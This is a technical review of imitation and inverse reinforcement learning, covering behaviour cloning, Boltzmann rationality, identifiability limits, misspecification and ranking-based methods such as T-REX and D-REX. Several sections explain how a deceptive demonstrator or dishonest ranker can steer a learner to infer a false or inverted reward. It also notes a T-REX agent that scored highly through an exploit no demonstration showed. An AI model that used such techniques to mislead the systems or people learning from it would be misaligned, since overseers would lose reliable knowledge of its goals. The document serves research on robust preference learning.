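# Learning from demonstrators of unknown intent in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

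## How machines learn from demonstrations, and what they assume about intent

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task from records of a person or another system performing it. The performer is called the demonstrator. Each record, called a demonstration, lists the situations the demonstrator met and the action it took in each. Engineers use this approach when a task is easier to show than to specify. Many people can drive, for example, but in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that they themselves could write a formula for scoring how well someone drives.

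The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents two main ways to learn from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning directly learns how the demonstrator acts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the demonstrator's goal from their actions, and a machine can then pursue that goal in situations the demonstrator never faced.

Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both depend on an assumption about why the demonstrator acted as it did. In cloning, someone makes that assumption when they decide the behaviour is worth copying. In IRL, the assumption is built into the method as a behavioural model, which describes how a demonstrator's goal leads to its actions.

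### A drive home in formal terms

A navigation app records a commuter's route as she drives home from work. Her state is the junction she is at, and her actions are the roads she can take from there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Hers might be to take the motorway at the first junction with probability 0.8 and the back road with probability 0.2. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what she is trying to achieve. If she cares only about time, the reward is minus the minutes spent: −10 for the motorway, −5 for the road from the motorway exit to her house, and −20 for the back road, which goes all the way to her house. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another together form a Markov decision process.

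Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the motorway is worth −10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −14.5, and the back road is worth −20. Each of these totals is a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) defines the occupancy measure as the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. For the commuter it is 0.8 for the motorway, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the exit road and 0.2 for the back road. Multiplying each figure by its reward and adding the results gives −15.6, the value of her policy. Always taking the motorway would have given −14.5, so her suboptimality, the reward she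 loses compared with the best possible policy, is 1.1.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the value of a policy can be split into the occupancy measure, which does not depend on the reward, and the reward itself. The app records only what the commuter does, so it has data on the occupancy measure but no direct record of the rewards, which come from what she wants.

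### Copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict which action the demonstrator would take in a given state. The common version uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose the app has logged 100 trips, 80 of them by the motorway. If a policy takes the motorway with probability p, the probability of this log is proportional to p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰, which is highest at p = 0.8. So the clone takes the motorway four times in five. With many states and a neural network in place of the single number p, the learner minimises the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps, where π(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to the recorded action a in state s. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

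Small mistakes can snowball in such a copy. One wrong turn takes it to a road that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this logarithmic loss keeps the damage smaller than earlier theory suggested. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and its policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy falls short of it by no more than

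8R · ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. For a total reward between 0 and 1, a thousand candidates, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 0.085.

Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator's policy in this result is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The guarantee holds for any reward function within the range because the copy behaves nearly as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator does badly by the standard the user cares about, the copy will do about as badly.

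### Working back to the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the simplest form of the inverse problem, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and seeks the reward function that makes it so. They characterised all the reward functions that qualify and found far too many. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, for example, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rest, they suggested the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible tiebreaker, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the demonstrator's own reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

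Abbeel and Ng described each state by a list of features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. A policy's value then depends only on its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If two policies have nearly the same feature expectations, they have nearly the same value under any such weights, including the demonstrator's. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is small. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward, although the algorithm may never have identified that reward.

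"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its algorithm on a simulated highway. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced both. For the nasty style, it gave collisions a positive weight, and the collision feature was 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy. For the nice style, the weight was negative and the learned policy hit almost nothing. The nasty result counts as a success for this method because the learner only has to do well by the driver's own standard.

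Real drivers are less consistent than this, and no single reward may make everything they do optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with that by predicting a probability for every route. Many probability distributions reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. It has a simple form:

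P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely. To fit the weights, the learner again maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. At each step it compares the observed feature counts with those the model predicts and adjusts the weights to close the difference.

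Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, to train and test a model of route choice. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. They assumed that each driver was heading for a destination while trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. The model does not account for drivers who pick a road because of what an observer will conclude from it.

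### The Boltzmann formula and what β means

A close relative of the maximum-entropy model applies the exponential to single actions instead of whole paths:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

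The two models can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first road. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the path with its own first road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows large it takes the best action almost every time. At intermediate values it makes mistakes, and those that lose little reward are more common than those that lose a lot, which is a fair first description of many human errors.

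Pitis derives the formula from a few axioms. The central one is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between how often an agent picks two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis accepts that this axiom fails where actions are similar or correlated. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway four times as often as the back road, and the council opens a second back road just like the first. The formula then gives weights of 4, 1 and 1, and the motorway's share drops from 80% to 67%, though nothing that matters to her has changed.

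With two options the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (Q(A) − Q(B)).

The commuter took the motorway on 80 of 100 trips and the back road on the other 20, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the motorway. If β = 1, the motorway's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The true gap, measured in minutes, was 5.5, and the same trips fit that gap equally well if β is about 0.25. Choices of this kind determine only the product of β and the gap, so a learner has to assume a value of β to infer the gap itself.

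A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's rationality does some harm, though not always much. In small grid-based simulations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that slightly underestimating rationality appeared to work better than overestimating it. A plausible reason is that when the assumed rationality, β, is too high, the learner treats mistakes as very unlikely and distorts its reward estimate to explain them. With only two options, a wrong but positive β changes the size of the estimated reward difference but not which option is estimated to be better.

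Deception can reverse the sign of the inferred preference. Suppose the commuter likes the back road because it is quiet, and knows that the app will send other drivers down any road its users seem to favour. She takes the motorway on 80 trips in 100 to keep them off the back road. The app still calculates a gap of 1.39 in favour of the motorway.

A longer log doesn't help either. With 100 trips, the usual 95% interval around the estimate runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. With 10,000 trips in the same proportion, it narrows to between 1.34 and 1.44, but her true preference is negative. The same problem arises if the learner considers only two hypotheses, that she prefers the motorway by 1.39 or the back road by 1.39, and starts with even odds. After eight motorway trips in ten, the odds for the motorway are 4⁶, about 4,000 to 1. After 80 in 100, they are 4⁶⁰, about 10³⁶ to 1. The arithmetic is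 correct, but the learner wrongly assumes that she chooses roads for their own sake. A week of trips from before she knew about the recording would reveal more about her preference than another year of the log.

### Five kinds of demonstrator

In this report, a demonstrator's intent means what it wants, including what it wants the learner to believe. The cases fall into five kinds.

1. The demonstrator shares the intended goal but errs. The commuter wants the quickest way home, as the app's users do, and sometimes misjudges the traffic. Her errors may be random slips. They may fade with practice, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), where the demonstrator's own estimate of the reward starts out wrong and converges to the truth. Or they may be systematic: Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future in a different pattern from the one most IRL methods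 assume.
2. The demonstrator pursues another goal and ignores the learner. The commuter likes the view from the motorway bridge and has never given the app a thought. Abbeel and Ng's nasty driving, taken at face value, belongs here. IRL may recover such a goal quite well, but nothing in the method marks it as the wrong one to adopt.
3. The demonstrator wants to inform. Driving with a new neighbour in the passenger seat, the commuter takes the route that makes the layout of the town clearest, even if it is slower. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human and a machine on the same side, and prove that a human who simply acts as well as possible in isolation is not playing it optimally.
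4. The demonstrator wants to hide its goal. The commuter varies her route so that nobody who obtains the log can tell which road she prefers. She succeeds if the observer stays unsure.
5. The demonstrator wants to mislead. She takes the motorway so that the app will conclude she prefers it. This is deception: behaviour chosen in order to make the learner believe something false. Kim and colleagues draw the line between hiding and misleading in much the same place, with privacy methods producing uncertainty and deceptive ones producing wrong conclusions.

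Classical IRL suits a demonstrator who pursues its own goals and ignores any observer. With noise added, it also covers the simpler kinds of error. It does not cover the other three kinds of demonstrator.

All five commuters could leave the same log of 80 motorway trips in 100. One meant to take the motorway every day but took the back road by mistake 20 times. The one who hides her goal may also prefer the motorway, and may have sometimes taken the back road to disguise that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed how badly a learner can go wrong when it must infer both the goal and the behavioural model from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate discuss their impossibility theorems.

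### Why error and deception differ statistically

An honest error does not depend on the learning method, so a statistician can try to model it. The commuter misjudges the traffic in the same way whether the app clones her behaviour, fits a maximum-entropy model or throws the log away.

Random slips average out over many demonstrations. In 1988 Angluin and Laird introduced a simple model of such slips for learning a yes-or-no rule from examples, in which each label flips with the same fixed probability, whatever the example. If a commuter always means to take the motorway but randomly takes another route on 30% of her trips, the log still shows the motorway about 70% of the time, and the majority becomes more reliable as trips accumulate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general result that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy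 as long as the flip rate is not too close to one half.

Systematic errors are worse, because more data will not remove them. Skalse and Abate show that even a slightly wrong discount factor in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. But researchers can measure this kind of bias in other settings and include it in the model, and the demonstrator does not respond by acquiring a new one.

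A deceiver can respond to what the learner does. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed the extreme case, an adversary with unlimited computing power who sees the whole history of the learner's computation and controls a fraction η of the examples. Such an adversary sharply lowers the fraction of bad examples a learner can tolerate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* reports their result that no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however many examples it collects.

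A simple case shows where the figure comes from. Two candidate rules agree everywhere except in one situation, which makes up a share ε of the honest examples. The adversary controls a share η of the data and uses all of it for false examples of that situation. The data then contain a share (1 − η)ε of true examples of the situation and a share η of false ones. When these shares are equal, at η = ε/(1 + ε), the data look the same whichever rule is correct. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of ε. To prevent the learner from guaranteeing an error rate below 5%, the adversary needs to control one example in 21, or 4.8%. Random flips at six times that rate would only slow the learner down.

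These theorems concern single yes-or-no labels, while imitation involves sequences of actions, so the numbers do not carry over directly. The theorems also assume an adversary stronger than any real demonstrator, who has limited time and limited knowledge of the learner. But they make the learner's task easier in one way by assuming that most of the data is honest, whereas a lone demonstrator who wants to mislead the learner produces all of the data.

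Such a demonstrator may not need to know much about the learning method either. Kim and colleagues observe that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL and a neural-network version of it all summarize the demonstrations by the same quantity, the demonstrator's average feature counts. Those averages follow from its occupancy measure, which is the one thing a demonstrator fully controls. The demonstrator can look for an occupancy measure that leads the learner to infer the wrong reward but reduces the demonstrator's own reward as little as possible. The commuter does this if she takes the motorway just often enough to keep the back road quiet.

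## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A cautious designer might stop assuming that the commuter follows the Boltzmann formula, and have the app learn from her log both what she wants and how her wants turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no log, however long, is enough to determine both. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

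### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a demonstrator as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner in their analysis knows the environment and all of π, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing from further observation.

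Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every day. At least three kinds of pair explain this:

- A rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the motorway has reward 1 and the back road 0.
- An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the motorway has reward −1 and the back road 0.
- An indifferent planner returns "take the motorway" whatever reward function it receives, so her reward function could be anything.

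Any policy compatible with a reward function R is also compatible with −R. Suppose a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies, produces the observed policy when given R. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the same policy. An indifferent planner, which produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given, makes every reward function compatible with that policy.

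Ng and Russell pointed out that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments reduces this ambiguity, but more environments don't help the learner tell a rational demonstrator from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward. A commuter who maximises R and one who minimises −R drive the same way in every town.

An app that inferred the reverse of a driver's preferences would send her down the road she likes least every day. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to give a general lower bound on the worst case. Whatever policy the learner adopts, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the optimal policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward function.

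A commuter who takes the motorway to keep the back road quiet behaves as if she had an anti-rational planner, so the concept is more than a mathematical curiosity.

### Why simplicity does not help

Learning from data always requires preferring some of the hypotheses that fit over others, and a common choice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given computer language. Their result depends on the language, which must meet a condition involving four operations.

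Three of the operations take a compatible pair, run the planner on the reward to obtain π, and repackage π as a degenerate pair. One gives the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another gives a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. The remaining one gives the same pair with both signs flipped. The fourth operation flips the signs of any pair's planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these operations ever adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program. In such a language:

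- the three degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with π;
- the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

The proofs are short. Applying one of the first three operations to the simplest compatible pair adds at most c bits to its length. Flipping the signs twice restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two twins differ by at most c bits. The formal setting has discrete states, finitely many actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and policies that always take the same action in the same state. Such policies can still represent behaviour that depends on the past or appears random, because a state can include the whole history and a source of pseudo-randomness.

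The constant c is a weak point. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, a gap of c bits means odds of up to 2ᶜ to 1. With c = 10, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, which would satisfy most engineers if they favoured the right twin. Data would never change these odds, because both twins predict the same actions. A language with a built-in command for finding a maximum but not a minimum would favour the rational twin. But a designer who chose the language for that reason would be assuming that people usually pursue what they want, and that assumption does not come from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and that a contrived one could give the true pair the shortest code of all.

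They also argue, without proving it, that any pair people would accept as a fair account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For example, in one experiment on anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full planner would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and each product, such as wine or chocolate. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A simplicity prior fails to single out the reasonable pair even if this conjecture is wrong, and if it is right, the prior favours the degenerate pairs.

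Other measures of simplicity work little better. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent pair remains just as competitive. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others could still meet this requirement.

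### What other evidence can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions that it cannot deduce from observation, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. The learner would still need one if it asked the commuter which road she prefers, because her answer is another action and helps only if the learner assumes that she answers truthfully.

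The theorem does allow for evidence about how a demonstrator decides. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls with a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. If she wants money, she called because she trusted the odds. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she called because she trusted his confidence and expects to lose. Her call is therefore consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand.

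An observer could distinguish the two possibilities by reading her decision procedure. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The observer still has to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, which is much harder to check in a brain than in a short program.

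Another way to separate goals from errors is to use tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it maps new behaviour directly to a reward without an explicit planner. The paper proves that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this method makes the best possible use of the behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. In principle, it could also handle an anti-rational commuter, because the training examples would show her taking roads she dislikes.

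The guarantee holds only if behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. A deceiver can break that condition by acting honestly on tasks whose rewards the learner knows and misleadingly on the rest. The labels also must come from someone who knows the true rewards, so they supply the information that behaviour lacks.

A more modest approach is to consider every model that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's whole world model, which includes its beliefs about how parts of its environment are related as well as its rewards. It works out the set of actions the agent might take in a changed environment, given all the world models consistent with its past behaviour.

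### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Most IRL methods avoid the theorem by fixing the planner in advance. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined how wrong the assumed planner can be for the standard models, given unlimited data. In their setup, the demonstrator produces its policy from its true reward by some rule g, and the learner finds a reward that would produce the same policy under its assumed rule f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one, and they use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

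The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard, because it treats all of the demonstrator's actions as optimal. The commuter who takes the motorway on 80 of 100 trips and the back road on the other 20 therefore appears to find the two roads equally good. Any departure from optimal behaviour distorts the inferred reward in a similar way.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust. By the weaker standard, it is robust to a different rule g if and only if, for every reward function and in every state, the actions that g makes most likely are exactly the optimal ones. A Boltzmann learner always infers a reward under which the most frequent action is the best, so it is right about the best action exactly when the demonstrator takes that action most often. The theorem assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, that every state is reachable,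 and that the rules give every action a positive probability.

The remaining actions can still end up in the wrong order. Suppose that out of every 100 trips, the commuter takes the best of three roads on 50, a nearly as good but unfamiliar one on 10, and a poor but familiar one on 40. The app correctly identifies the best road, but if roadworks close it, the app will send her down the poor one. By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β.

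Ordinary noise usually satisfies the weaker condition. Suppose the commuter picks one of k roads at random on a fraction q of her trips and takes the best road on the rest. She then takes the best road with probability 1 − q + q/k and each other road with probability q/k, so the best road remains the most likely choice for any q below 1. If there are only two roads and her slips always put her on the wrong one, the condition fails only when she slips on at least half of her trips. Systematic bias can break the condition more easily, for example if she always underestimates the delays on one road.

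A deceiver can deliberately break the condition by taking a worse action slightly more often than the best one. A commuter who prefers the back road can make the app rank the two routes in the wrong order by taking the motorway on just over half of her trips. She can also limit the deception to the junctions where it matters to her.

### How small errors become large ones

A test of whether two rewards are equivalent cannot distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

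A small change in the observed policy causes only a small error in the inferred reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous behavioural model meets this condition, including the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, a commuter who values the motorway 0.02 more than the back road takes the motorway 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.5% of the time. Their rewards are at distance 1, but their behaviour differs by only one percentage point. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not help, because a reward can be large in ways that don't affect behaviour.

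Errors in the discount factor γ show how that can happen. The commuter's rewards are −10 for the motorway, −5 for the exit road and −20 for the back road, and her discount factor is 0.9. If we subtract 900 from the motorway's reward and add 1,000 to the exit road's, the changes cancel because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and the motorway route is still worth −14.5. She would drive the same way under either set of rewards.

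The changes to the rewards do not cancel in an app that assumes γ = 0.89. At that discount factor, the motorway route is worth −14.45 under the original rewards and −24.45 under the altered ones, compared with −20 for the back road. The two sets of rewards therefore rank the roads in opposite orders and are at distance 1. The app gives the same answer in both cases because the driving it observes is the same, so its answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two sets.

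Skalse and Abate prove more generally that any error in γ, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 for all the standard models, as long as actions affect what happens next. The same holds for errors in the assumed effects of actions. In one of their examples, two reward functions are identical on a slippery grid, where moves often go diagonally, but on a grid with exact moves, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

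These are worst cases. Few people would expect rewards near ±1,000 for a 15-minute drive, and a learner that ruled them out would avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, but the designer must then be sure that the allowed rewards still include the true one.

Better estimation does not separate an agent's goals from its errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces reward recovery to standard prediction tasks and bounds the estimation errors from limited data. But if the assumed decision model is wrong, the recovered reward may differ from the agent's own.

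### Biases that help and biases that mislead

How much this matters in practice depends on the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and Boltzmann noise. They simulated the demonstrators so that they could check the inferred reward against the true one, which is impossible with real people. Each bias changed one part of the calculation that a rational planner uses to value its actions.

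The main experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Demonstrations were 3, 15 or 30 steps long. The learner computed the exact probability of each reward function, and its score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and giving all 64 equal probability scores about 4.16.

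When the learner knew the bias exactly, irrational demonstrators were often more informative than rational ones. With 30 steps, every bias except the one modelling loss aversion was, at its best setting, more informative than full rationality. Optimism was the most informative, followed by a bias that made demonstrators misjudge how random their environment was, and then by Boltzmann noise.

A simulated driving task shows why. The driver had to merge into a lane between two cars, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned:

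| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever weight it gave to speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing about that weight. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference. Similarly, a commuter who always took the road she liked less would reveal her preference to an app that knew about this habit.

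When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, the results reversed, and inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In a grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because it did not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The learner concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one. Assuming the right type of bias often worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Assuming a different form of short-sightedness from the true one often worked better too.

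These results come from simulated demonstrators in mostly small environments, and Chan and colleagues did not offer a practical way to find out which biases a real person has.

Recent work has begun to relax the assumption that a demonstrator behaves in one fixed way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers demonstrators who are still discovering what they like. If the only assumption is that their average loss per step shrinks towards zero, a learner can keep track of the best action by copying their most recent choice in each state. It has no guarantee of recovering how much worse the other actions are, because a demonstrator who settles on the best action may reveal little about the rest. If the demonstrators' choices instead converge to the Boltzmann formula with a known β, their continuing mistakes provide that information, and the paper proves bounds on the error in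 the inferred values.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who attend to different things at different times. It fits one set of rationality parameters to a person's initial demonstrations and another to extra demonstrations that target particular features of the task, but assumes the same reward explains both. This assumption, which is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, suits a helpful user who overlooked something the first time. But a demonstrator who consistently misled the robot in both sets would fit the model just as well.

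## Learning a reward when every demonstrator is flawed

A policy cloned from a poor driver drives poorly. Most IRL methods do little better, because they look for a reward that makes the observed driving close to optimal. To outperform every demonstrator, a learner needs further information about which behaviour is worse, or how much worse. Researchers have supplied this by ranking the demonstrations and, more recently, by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best.

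### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. The user gives it a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that the rewards along a better demonstration add up to more than those along a worse one. If R(i) is the total predicted reward of demonstration i, the model's probability that j is better than i is

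P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))).

Training minimises a loss equal to the sum of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability that the network's rewards give to the user's ranking of a pair. P comes from the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the user's choice between whole demonstrations. Suppose the network assigns rewards of −15 and −20 to two of the commuter's trips. The pair adds 0.007 to the loss if the user ranked the first trip higher, and 5.007 if the user ranked the second higher. In the second case, training adjusts the rewards to fit the user's ranking better.

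A reward learned this way can rate unseen behavior above the best demonstration. If the lower-ranked trips all involved more time in traffic, the network can learn to lower the reward for each minute in traffic. A route with less traffic than any in the log then gets a higher total reward than every recorded trip, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can find it. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any unranked set of demonstrations.

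Brown and colleagues got flawed demonstrations by recording a reinforcement-learning agent at successive points in its training, then ranked the recordings by their true scores. With 12 demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games. The exception was Hero, a maze game, where T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. T-REX made a simulated one-legged robot hop 15.1 units forward, compared with 3.7 in the best demonstration. It moved a four-legged robot only 7.3 units with the better of two sets of demonstrations, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

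A learner can score highly without having learned the goal. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its learned reward matched the true score poorly. The agent scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

T-REX tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. When the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring demonstrations of the hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, and collected six judgements per pair. The most common answers agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing in the racing game Enduro, which had the lowest agreement.

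A dishonest judge can do much more damage than a careless one. If R fits a ranking, −R fits the reversed ranking just as well, so a judge who reverses every pair teaches T-REX to reward what the user wants to avoid. The training loss would be as low as with an honest judge.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the judge. Their method, D-REX, works in four steps:

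1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing a share of its actions with random ones, and vary that share from almost none to all.
3. Rank each run above every run with more noise.
4. Train a T-REX reward on this ranking and optimise a policy for it.

The noise shows which features of the behaviour matter. If collisions become more common as the noise increases, the learned reward will penalise them. If the colour of the sky is the same at every noise level, the learner can ignore it.

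D-REX used one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games, again from partly trained agents. It generated 100 ranked runs per task from these demonstrations and beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The table compares the Atari scores of both methods with the best demonstration each received. The methods received different demonstrations, so the table does not show which is better.

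| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Both sets of results are the best of three training runs. Some of the improvement also needed little knowledge of the demonstrator's goal. An agent given a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed in the game scored 5,584 in Beam Rider and 17,074 in Q\*bert, though almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest. D-REX agents sometimes stayed on the start screen collecting small rewards, so the researchers added runs in which the player did nothing and ranked them last, a human judgement about quality that the demonstrations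 had not supplied.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrators. They wrote the true reward as a weighted sum of features plus an error, and showed that the learned policy does better than the average demonstration if

J\* − J(D) > e₁ + 2e₂ / (1 − γ).

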